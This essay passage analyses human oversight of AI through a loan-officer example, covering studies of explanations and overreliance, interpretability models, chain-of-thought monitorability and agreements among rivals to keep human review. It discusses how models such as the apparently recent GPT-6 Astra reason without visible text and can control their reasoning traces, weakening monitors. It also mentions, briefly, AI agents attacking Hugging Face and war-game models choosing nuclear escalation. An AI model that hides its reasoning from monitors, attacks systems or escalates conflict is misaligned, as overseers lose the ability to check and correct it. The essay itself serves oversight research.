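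The large percentage gains come from a small number of puzzles. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean the players gained five, three, two and one puzzles. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Some of the teaching also failed, as players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted more familiar ideas.

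Learning from a machine does not necessarily enable people to correct it. Understanding AlphaZero's queen sacrifice makes a grandmaster a better player, but not much better at telling when AlphaZero is wrong. Even the best correspondence players now hardly ever improve on a program's choice of move.

The teaching also takes time and money. Schut and colleagues gave each player only a few puzzles because each one took so long to analyse, even though the players were among the best in the world. A lender would have to pay its officers while they learned how the model reaches its decisions, and pay again whenever it replaced the model, so the teaching would raise the cost of oversight before lowering it.

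### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An officer doesn't need to become as good as the model if she can recognise its mistakes. Many researchers hoped that explanations would reduce overreliance, which is when a person accepts an AI's wrong answer.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with online workers, who judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the sentences that had most influenced the AI.

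For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of its answer reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in this task or the other two.

That average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the explanations persuaded people without helping them tell good advice from bad. For book reviews, explanations helped a little even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily see those mistakes. Among people who judged beer reviews, 70% of those shown the most carefully written explanations found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those shown only its confidence. A lender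 that surveyed its officers might therefore wrongly conclude that explanations were working.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI, whether or not it was right. It also cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help because they don't let people check the AI's answer.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. Five experiments with 731 people support this argument. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which was wrong in one test maze out of five. The AI explained its answer by highlighting a path to the exit, and whenever it was wrong, the path went through a wall.

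- In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path didn't reduce overreliance. People could solve a small maze almost as easily without it.
- In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it did, because following the path was much easier than solving the maze.
- Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same information but didn't help, since people had to trace them through the maze step by step.
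- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People relied on wrong answers less when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results suggest that a lender should ask how long it takes an officer to use the explanation to find a mistake, not just whether she understands it. They also suggest that explanations can't make up for bad incentives inside the firm. An officer with 240 files a day has little reason to use the explanations to check for mistakes.

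In the maze experiments, the explanation always revealed the mistake to anyone who looked, but an explanation of a loan decision may not. If the lender's model overlooked a duplicated invoice, an explanation that put the two copies side by side would reveal the mistake just as well. If the file doesn't mention the burst pipe that caused the bakery's loss, however, an accurate explanation of the refusal would show the officer only that the bakery made a loss, which is true and gives her no reason to doubt the decision.

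### Newer experiments with language models

Explanations written by language models may work better than older kinds. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with different kinds of help:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
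| Its predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both follow good advice and reject bad advice, which the explanations in the study by Bansal and colleagues mostly did not do. Judging by the figures, the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers did worse than they would have by accepting every one, while people with the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone.

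That is good news for human review, but people with the best explanations still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. Explanations are also easier to check on the LSAT than in a loan decision, because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, while a loan file often lacks some of the information needed to decide.

Showing people the evidence might help more than explaining the AI. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes methods that get people to consider the evidence for themselves from methods that help them understand the AI and its reliability. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made people rely on a language model more, while links to sources helped them reject its wrong answers. But the physicians described earlier were much worse at resisting wrong advice that came with a citation. A source may help people who read it but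 mislead those who are merely reassured that it exists, and an officer with two minutes per file probably won't read it.

Some systems force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in earlier research this reduced overreliance but also led people to reject good advice more often. They also report that people performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that sells AI to lenders may therefore lose sales if it offers the version that makes loan officers more careful.

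Predicting a model's answers is also different from checking them. Kim and colleagues suggest testing what a user has learned by asking her to predict the model's answers to new questions. But an officer could predict every refusal the model makes without knowing which were mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* therefore proposes measuring whether an explanation helps people separate right answers from wrong ones. A lender that plants known errors in its files could do this by comparing officers who see the explanations with officers who don't. If it also recorded the time spent on each file, it would have most of the data it needed to recalculate *g*.

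### When understanding leads to more delegation

A good explanation can make people trust a model more, which gives them a reason to stop checking it. Stopping can be harmful even if the trust is justified.

In the version of the ten-firm example where *d* is 4, each firm keeps review. If engineers use a better understanding of the model to fix half of its mistakes, *d* falls to 2 while *g* stays at 3. All ten firms then drop review, and each ends up at 3 − 20 = −17 instead of 0, even though the model is safer and everyone understands it correctly. If the explanation had only persuaded managers that the mistakes had halved, *d* would still be 4 and each firm would end up at 3 − 40 = −37.

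This isn't a good reason to leave the mistakes in the model. If something else, such as a rule binding all ten firms, kept them from dropping review, they could have both the better model and the officers. But progress in understanding AI can weaken a firm's own reasons for caution before enough of the danger is gone.

People may also follow an AI more when they can't see its reasons. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a mathematical model. An officer and an AI may disagree because the AI noticed something she missed, such as the duplicated invoice, or because they give different weight to something both noticed, such as the bakery's bad year. If the AI shows what it used, she will accept the correction about the invoice but may trust her own judgement about the bad year. If it gives only a recommendation, she can't tell which kind of disagreement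 it is and may give way in case she has missed something.

In the model, hiding the AI's reasons can make decisions more accurate. Weak officers sometimes reject good advice to look like strong officers, who rely on their own judgement. If strong officers also follow the AI more often, weak ones can follow it without embarrassment. Hiding the reasons can also lead an officer to investigate more, because if she saw the AI's evidence, she might decide the recommendation looks sensible without phoning the baker.

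The model assumes that officers are perfectly rational and that each decision involves two pieces of evidence, only one of which matters. In its main version, officers and the AI can overlook a sign but never see one that isn't there. Real officers may just click "approve" when they get no reasons. An officer who defers to the AI because she can't see why it disagrees with her also has less control over the loans, even if they improve. A lender that cares about control therefore shouldn't judge explanations only by whether they make loan decisions more accurate.

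### A model in which interpretability can do harm

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study how a person should set rules for an AI whose aims and abilities are uncertain. In one of their examples, greater interpretability can leave that person worse off. The example is abstract, but it could describe a lender whose AI decides how much to lend to each customer:

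- The right loan is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1 (in millions of pounds, say). The AI knows the right amount and is able to lend any amount.
- The AI prefers to lend the right amount plus a bias *b*, which is never negative. The lender doesn't know *b*, only how likely its different values are.
- The lender's loss is the square of the error, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.
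- The lender can't change what the AI wants. It can only restrict the amounts that the AI may lend.

Let *m* be the average of the possible biases and *v* their variance, a measure of their spread around that average. Bergemann and colleagues call an AI more interpretable when *v* is lower. They prove that the lender can do no better than a single cap on loans at 1 − √(*m*² + *v*), as long as no possible bias exceeds the cap.

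If the possible biases are also spread symmetrically around the average, a small fall in *v* changes the lender's loss in proportion to the cap minus 2*m*. When the cap is more than twice the average bias, greater interpretability reduces the loss. When the cap is less than twice the average bias, greater interpretability increases it. Their formulas give these results:

| Possible biases | What the lender knows | Best cap | Average loss |
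|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The bias | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 0 or 0.2, equally likely | Only the odds | 0.86 | 0.015 |
| 0.35 | The bias | 0.65 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 or 0.5, equally likely | Only the odds | 0.62 | 0.064 |
| 0.2 or 0.5, equally likely | Which one its AI has | 0.80 or 0.50 | 0.056 |

If the AI's average bias is 0.1, the lender does better when it is certain of the bias. If the average is 0.35, the lender does slightly better with an AI whose bias might be 0.2 or 0.5 than with one whose bias is known to be 0.35. The cap prevents much of the damage if the bias is 0.5, and the lender benefits from the AI's better judgement if the bias is 0.2.

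The last row shows why this is a weak argument against studying AI systems. In the formula, lowering *v* means replacing an AI that might be better or worse than average with one that is certainly average, which is a choice between two ways of training an AI. A lender that investigates the AI it already has will find out whether the bias is 0.2 or 0.5 and can then set the right cap, which reduces its average loss from 0.064 to 0.056. In this set-up, a lender that learns more about its AI can't do worse on average, because it could always ignore what it learned and keep the old cap.

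Another of their results, that alignment and interpretability each make the other more valuable, fits the lender's situation better. The lender gives a less biased AI more freedom, so it has more to gain from knowing what the AI will do. But interpretability also leads to more delegation here, even though the lender makes no mistakes. For the same average bias, a lender that is certain of the AI's bias sets a higher cap than one that is uncertain (0.90 instead of 0.86, or 0.65 instead of 0.62).

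The lender in this model also has no rivals, so it can choose the cap that is best for it. A lender with rivals might know its AI's bias exactly and work out that it should cap loans at £650,000, but still raise the cap because its customers could borrow more elsewhere.

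## Whether competition makes AI systems harder to understand

Better explanations might persuade a lender to keep its loan officers, but the lender first needs a model whose reasoning the officers can follow. If such models are slower or cost more to run, competition could push them out of the market, as it does the officers. Agentic interpretability, which relies on a model that teaches its users, faces the same risk because rivals don't have to pay for such a model.

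Most of the evidence concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. A model assessing the bakery might write that profits fell last year, that the file gives no reason for the fall, and that it will therefore refuse the loan. An officer who read this would know to phone the baker. Developers also use this text to monitor AI agents, typically by having a second model read it. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that models sometimes write reasoning that doesn't match how they reached their answer, but a person can read the text without special tools.

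Researchers call this kind of legibility "monitorability". The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

### How visible reasoning is changing

Newer models can do more without writing anything down. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026, on maths problems without letting it write out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only those that would take about 6 minutes. Both times are rough estimates of difficulty. AISI had also warned that an estimate it made for OpenAI in September might have been too high, because Astra could have seen the test problems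 in training.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The institute had expected some weakening. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

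OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes models' written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. The researchers indirectly measured monitorability by testing how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning text contains. Models that had learned to predict text better could do more without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase its control over its reasoning text, as could training on text written by other models. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In March, OpenAI had published a more reassuring result, in which further training quickly reduced models' control over their reasoning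 text.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), also points to how people use the models as a cause. A model's reasoning is now mixed with its messages to people and other AIs and with its use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, so it can no longer leave the reasoning entirely unsupervised.

None of these causes depends on competition. A company without rivals would also find that a smarter model writes down less of its reasoning, but it could wait until it had another way to check the model, while a company with close rivals would fall behind if it waited. Competition may therefore make AI harder to understand mainly by pushing companies to build more capable models sooner.

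Competition could also act more directly, through the way companies design their models. OpenAI denies that a new design feature in Astra explains much of the decline. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the evidence that OpenAI published with the model, accepts that greater capability explains a large part of the decline but argues that the drop was too far off the earlier trend for this to be the only cause. The cause matters because a company can reverse a design choice, but if greater capability is the whole explanation, it can avoid the decline only by finding new training methods or building a less capable model.

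### The monitorability tax

The monitorability tax is what a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. The developer may have to run a slower or more expensive model, or avoid otherwise useful training methods. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* uses the term and calls for researchers to measure the tax and try to lower it.

OpenAI already tries to reward its models for their results without grading the reasoning that led to them. Pachocki explains that a model trained this way has no direct incentive to hide bad ideas in its reasoning. But the company gives up an obvious way to correct reasoning it dislikes. Following the rule also takes care, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken it by accident.

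An ordinary language model passes each piece of text through its layers once, so for a long chain of reasoning it has to write down intermediate steps and read them back. A looped transformer sends its internal numbers through some of the same layers several times before it writes anything, so part of its reasoning never becomes text. Astra uses this technique, also called recurrent depth, to a limited extent.

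Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, reports that in some studies looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so the more readable design needed two to ten times as much for the same performance. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the tax, but it probably overstates what a developer would pay. Computing is only part of the price of an AI service, and savings found in a study may not hold for the largest models. A model that loops only a little saves less, but it still writes out much of its reasoning.

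Other research suggests that keeping models monitorable creates a smaller competitive disadvantage. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026), which proposes building models out of separate modules, estimates the cost disadvantage of similar approaches at only a few percentage points. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. If this works on the largest models, a developer might keep the models' reasoning readable by adding one training stage.

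Developers would find it hard to keep their models' reasoning readable if doing so put them at a large disadvantage. Pachocki has said that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a much older model, so OpenAI seems to be holding back. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains why restraint may not last. Readable reasoning benefits everyone, not just the developer, so a developer that considers only its own benefit will give up too much of it.

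### When the cheaper model also costs the officers their jobs

The same thing can happen to the ten firms when they buy AI. Suppose a lender's officers can review each file in nine minutes because they can read the model's reasoning. Review then costs £0.75 million a year, less than the £1 million of harm the lender would bear without it, so the lender keeps its officers. Running the model costs another £0.4 million a year.

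A supplier now offers an equally accurate model whose reasoning nobody can read. Officers would need 18 minutes to review each of this model's files, at a total cost of £1.5 million, so the lender would drop review if it switched. The table assumes that the supplier passes on all of its savings on computing, and that unreviewed loans do the same harm with either model.

| Computing saved by the unreadable model | Lender's saving on AI (£ million) | Cost of keeping the readable model and review (£ million) | Own share of harm if it gives up both (£ million) | What the lender does |
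|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | Keeps both |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1 | Keeps both |
| 90% | 0.36 | 1.11 | 1 | Gives up both |

The lender will pay a monitorability tax of up to £0.25 million. In the last row, it gains only £0.11 million by giving up both the readable model and review. If all ten lenders do the same, each saves £1.11 million but suffers £10 million of harm, leaving it £8.89 million worse off. The ten would be better off together keeping the readable model at any tax below £9.25 million each, 37 times the most one lender will pay by itself.

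### Commercial reasons to stay readable

Readable reasoning also benefits the developer, which offsets part of the tax. Engineers can use it to find out why a model went wrong. Pachocki calls it an extremely important tool for studying how OpenAI's models behave in situations unlike their training. Outside investigators relied heavily on it to work out how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company that can't explain such an attack will find it harder to prevent the next one, and customers may not want to give its agents access to their systems.

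Companies had commercial reasons to study their models before written reasoning became important. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen of them, or 24%, were about understanding the inner workings of models, more than on any other subject except human feedback. The review describes three incentives for safety research in general:

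- A good reputation attracts staff and customers.
- Research can help a company comply with regulations, including proposed rules that AI decisions be explainable.
- Some safety research also makes a company's products more useful.

The number of interpretability papers a company publishes is weak evidence of how hard it tries to keep its models understandable. Companies can publish interpretability research without revealing much to competitors, so they may publish more of it than of other safety work. A company can also publish excellent interpretability papers while building models that are harder to interpret.

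Some of these incentives have grown stronger since 2024. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the EU's code of practice, developers' reports on monitorability go to the EU's AI Office. A company might also lose staff if it trained a model that couldn't be monitored. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading company trained a large unmonitorable language model would be "one of the darkest" of the current AI era.

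The effect of the law is less certain. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that gains in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinize. If a court needs a readable record to trace harm to a developer, unreadable reasoning could reduce how much of the harm the developer has to pay for. The developer would then have another reason to stop keeping its AI's reasoning readable.

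Customers also create pressure both for and against readable models. They may want to understand a model they rely on, but Kahn reports that many businesses are complaining about the cost of the best ones. They also don't always see the reasoning they help pay to keep readable. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw reasoning to customers, while OpenAI's reasoning models provide only summaries. Google shows the reasoning in its own console but not to customers' software. OpenAI says it hides the raw text mainly to avoid pressure to train the model to write more acceptable reasoning, and secondarily to stop rivals from training their own models on it. So even if OpenAI keeps Astra's reasoning readable for its own engineers, a loan officer who uses the model may see only a summary.

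### What developers have promised

Developers have promised less than they recommend. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several companies and other organisations, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to publish evaluations of monitorability and, "all else equal", not to train reasoning to "look nice". Because of the "all else equal" condition, a company losing customers to a cheaper rival could fairly argue that the advice on training does not apply to it.

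OpenAI went further in the document it published with Astra, writing that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. But it didn't name the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it. Anthropic's old promise to pause was more definite, but the company still replaced it because it expected that rivals wouldn't pause.

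Some people at OpenAI doubt that readable reasoning is worth defending as a principle. Joshua Achiam thinks it was always too fragile to be a basis for long-term safety. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that even if a useful tool will eventually fail, that is no reason to break it before there is a replacement. The most likely replacement is a monitor that examines a model's internal numbers. One OpenAI employee expects such monitors to work at least as well as reading the model's written reasoning within a year, but the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that they will work well so soon. If they do work well, a developer could give up readable reasoning and still check its models. The loan officer would gain much less, because she can't read the internal numbers and would have to trust whoever can.

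### What to ask a developer

Someone assessing a developer should first find out whether it absorbs the added cost of keeping its models' reasoning readable or passes that cost on to customers through higher prices. Customers who pay extra for reasoning they never see have little reason to stay when a rival charges less. The assessor should also ask for an example of a design the developer rejected because its reasoning would have been harder to read, and how much computing that design would have saved. A developer that can't give an example may be keeping its models' reasoning readable only because it hasn't yet had to give up anything to do so.

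The assessor should then ask what would make the developer stop paying to keep the model's reasoning readable. A useful answer includes a measurement, a limit, and what the developer will do if a model crosses it. If the developer would stop once a rival became much cheaper, the assessor should ask how much cheaper, since a company that can ignore a 5% saving may be unable to ignore a 90% one. The assessor should also ask how much the developer's engineers rely on the reasoning to debug the model. If they find another way to debug it, the developer loses a reason to pay, even though customers and regulators may still need readable text.

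These answers are of little use if nobody outside the company can check them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report regularly on how much complex reasoning their designs allow without it appearing in text, and to have outsiders verify those reports. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers give outsiders access to their models' written reasoning and publish four indicators of how natural and faithful that reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor detect problems. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four.

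## Whether informed rivals can agree to hold back

Rivals who can check on one another may be able to make a deal. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson thinks the key decision-makers could do so without much trouble, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and the states can regulate the companies. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power through competition. If researchers have solved alignment, truthful AI could warn these leaders of what was coming and help them bargain. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, and cooperation can be stable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

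This is probably the strongest argument that awareness is enough. In the one-round example, the ten firms dropped human review knowing they would all regret it, but none had to deal with the others afterwards.

### Ten firms that choose every year

Suppose the ten firms promise one another to keep review, and each decides every year whether to keep its promise. A firm that secretly drops review gains £2 million a year until the others find out, after *k* years. They then drop review too, and from then on every firm loses £7 million a year. Each firm values £1 next year at only *δ* pounds today, where *δ* is between 0 and 1.

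Cheating then brings in 2 a year for *k* years and loses 7 every year after that. With each year weighted by *δ*, the total is (2 − 9*δ*ᵏ)/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the promise brings in 0, so the firm keeps it if *δ*ᵏ is at least 2/9, or about 0.222.

| Weight on next year (*δ*) | Longest delay before detection that still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 149 years |
| 0.9 | 14 years |
| 0.6 | 2 years |
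| 0.5 | 2 years |
| 0.2 | None |

A patient firm is easy to deter from cheating. With *δ* at 0.9, the others have 14 years to catch it, so even weak inspection should be enough. But *δ* also has to reflect the chance that the arrangement will end for some other reason. If the firms see a one-in-three chance each year that new technology will make the promise irrelevant, *δ* falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and they have to catch a cheat within two years. AI developers who expect the next few years to settle who leads the field may behave like very impatient firms, however much they care about the long run.

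The number of firms makes only a moderate difference. If each firm's step still causes £10 million of harm, spread evenly among the firms, the others have 25 years to catch a cheat when there are four firms, 14 years when there are ten and 11 years when there are a hundred. With three or fewer, each firm bears enough of the harm to keep review without any promise. Davidson is still right that small numbers help, since four firms can watch one another more easily than a hundred can. The world has thousands of lenders, but a handful of governments could bind them.

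The calculation shows only that a promise could last. It is also stable for all ten firms to drop review every year, because no firm gains by restoring it alone. To switch from dropping review to keeping it, the firms need some way to coordinate, such as the public meeting that achieved nothing in the one-round example. A meeting could work here because each firm now has something to lose by breaking its word.

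Carrying out the threat would also hurt the honest firms. Once the nine honest firms catch a cheat, they can forgive it and get −1 each, or punish it by dropping review and get −7 each. A cheat might reasonably expect to be forgiven. A penalty that fell only on the cheat would be easier to believe.

### What could break the agreement

A firm that cheats might gain an advantage that it keeps after the others catch up, such as customers who never come back. Suppose this advantage is worth £5 million a year from the moment of detection. With *δ* at 0.9, the others then have to catch the cheat within 6 years instead of 14. If the advantage is worth £7 million a year, it cancels the whole punishment, and inspections that can only detect cheating after it has begun cannot deter it. Many people expect self-improving AI to give its owner this kind of advantage.

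New entrants are a more ordinary problem. Suppose lenders that never joined the agreement take customers from the ten, so that each member loses £2 million a year by keeping review and could recover it by dropping review. Cheating now makes a member £4 million a year better off instead of £2 million, and the others have 7 years to catch it. If each member loses £7 million a year by keeping review, the agreement leaves them no better off than having none.

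The loss of human skill makes mistakes permanent. Suppose an audit wrongly shows that a firm cheated, and the others drop review in response. If the firms still have their loan officers, they can clear up the misunderstanding and restore review a year later. A short punishment like this is often enough to deter cheating. When *δ* is 0.9 and the others catch a cheat after one year, a single year at −7 outweighs the 2 the cheat gained. But if the officers have retired or forgotten how to judge a loan, the firms can't restore review. The prospect of permanent collapse may deter cheating better, but a single false alarm would then end the agreement for good.

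### Whether it helps if everyone gets smarter

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees with Davidson that good AI advice is the biggest reason for hope, but he isn't sure it will be enough. In a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he said that everyone can see something bad coming and still find it very hard to coordinate against it. He gave the example of a looming world war, which attempts at prevention can make more likely. He also said that companies grow more bureaucratic as they age, even though everyone expects it.

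In an online discussion of the paper, Duvenaud asked whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined several local governments in a literal arms race, each with an AI diplomat as capable as a person. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it. But they might also race to be the first to commit to a demand so firmly that the others have to give way. Or the less sophisticated diplomats might refuse to sign a complicated power-sharing deal because they suspect it would eventually leave their side with nothing.

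How much better advisers help rivals reach a deal depends partly on what is preventing it. They should help a government that races only because it has overestimated its rival's arsenal. They help less when the obstacle is cheating, because they help cheats hide it as well as helping inspectors find it. In the ten-firm example, the outcome depends on whether *k* rises or falls, and general intelligence could move it in either direction.

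Even honest parties have to decide how to divide the gains from cooperation, and usually no division is obviously correct. If two countries agree to slow down, the one ahead will want to keep its lead, while the other will want to catch up first. Clever negotiators can find more possible deals, but also more arguments for the deal that suits their side.

Davidson wrote out a case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, hundreds of senior company staff, owners and officials would have to agree. They aren't going to die, so their selfish reasons to act are weak. Some refuse to deal with people whose ideology they despise, even when both sides would gain. Companies sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, so nobody gets the warnings. He still thinks change on this scale is unlikely.

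People may also ignore truthful advice, or it may go to the wrong people. A commenter asked Davidson why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers today. Duvenaud suspects that governments will keep fully loyal AI for themselves and allow citizens only a restricted version, since few would want an AI that could organise an effective protest against them.

Some evidence suggests that AI advisers can be reckless. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A study of 12 later models had similar results, and better reasoning didn't remove the danger. But these were war games with models that are now old, and a president's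 adviser would presumably have more information than a paragraph of instructions.

### How transparency changes incentives

The repeated example suggests that explaining AI better can sometimes help even when the trouble comes from incentives, contrary to what the reader who objected to agentic interpretability thought. Suppose *δ* is 0.6 and an inspector visits each lender every five years. A lender that drops review the day after a visit would get five years of extra profit, so it cheats. If clearer records let the inspector check every lender once a year, it keeps its officers. It behaves differently because its rivals would find out sooner, even though nobody has learned anything new about the harm and *g* and *d* haven't changed.

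In theory, perfect transparency can make an agreement hold even in a single round. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who act through computer programs that can read one another. Suppose each of the ten firms submits a program that keeps review if all ten programs are identical and drops it otherwise. All ten firms then keep review and get 0. A firm that submits any other program makes the other nine drop review, so it gets −7 at best and has no reason to switch. The agreement doesn't need a second year in which to punish cheating, because each program checks the others before it acts.

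This scheme is fragile because two programs that differ by even a comma aren't identical. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied programs that reason about each other instead. One kind cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove that "a proof of X would make X true", it can prove X. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both of them cooperate, so such a proof exists, and each program finds it.

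Another program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though this rule seems friendlier. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by the same logic as before, such a proof exists. People who write conditional promises into software or law could therefore get the opposite of what they intended, even if both sides can see all the terms.

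Real companies and states are also much harder to read than short programs. A lender can publish its rules and follow different ones. Davidson, arguing against his own position, says that one country's AI can't confirm that another country's AI will keep a commitment unless it inspects all of that AI's training data and code. The second country refuses, because the inspecting AI might pass on what it learns, and nobody has verified that AI either. He adds that a very strong commitment might require both sides to hand their military power to AI, which would conflict with the aim of preserving human control.

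### What an inspector can check today

Nuclear inspectors had the advantage of measuring physical objects. Fujimoto and Benz cite an example from the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked the same from outside, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Experts built a detector that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Either side could check the reading against an objective standard.

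Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent yet. Researchers can't reliably detect a harmful outcome before it happens, and interpretability isn't mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Some promises about AI are much easier to check than others, though:

| Promise | What an inspector could examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Not to build a very large data centre | Satellite images, power use, chip sales | A country could spread the chips over many small sites |
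| Not to train a model above a certain size | Records kept by the chips, and repeats of parts of the training | The chips must keep records that their owner can't fake |
| Not to deploy a dangerous model | Tests and interpretability | A model may behave differently under test, and experts may disagree |
| To keep a person in each decision | Planted errors, and how often people catch them | The inspector needs access to real decisions |

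In 2023, Yo Shavit, now at the OpenAI Foundation, proposed a way to check training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model, and inspectors would later repeat parts of the training to see whether the developer had described it truthfully. This would show how much computing power the developer used and roughly what it was used for, but not who makes the decisions once the model is in use.

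Promises about human control are hard to check because nominal oversight looks much like real oversight. A weapon that waits for a person's approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single setting. A lender might let an inspector plant bad files to test whether its reviewers catch them, but no army is likely to let a rival plant false entries in its list of targets.

Fujimoto and Benz also note some differences from the nuclear case, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the bomb. AI also changes so fast that a treaty may be out of date before negotiators finish it. Good measurement alone doesn't make an agreement last. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

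### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the usual example of countries that saw a danger and stopped it together. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to cut CFCs two years later, and then to phase them out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol.

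Knowledge helped a lot here, partly because the largest players didn't face much of a dilemma. The US just needed good science to show that cutting CFCs was in its own interest. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reviewed the US government's estimates in 2007. They put the cost to the country at about $21 billion and the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. In the ten-firm example's terms, *d* was more than sixty times *g*.

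Other countries had less to gain, but the treaty changed their incentives by restricting trade. Members could not buy CFCs from countries that stayed outside, and later could not sell to them. Scott Barrett, the economist who also ran the threshold experiments with students in Magdeburg, has argued that these rules turned the problem into a coordination game, because once enough countries had joined, staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Members could punish outsiders this way without damaging the ozone layer. From 1990, a fund also helped poorer countries pay for the switch away from CFCs.

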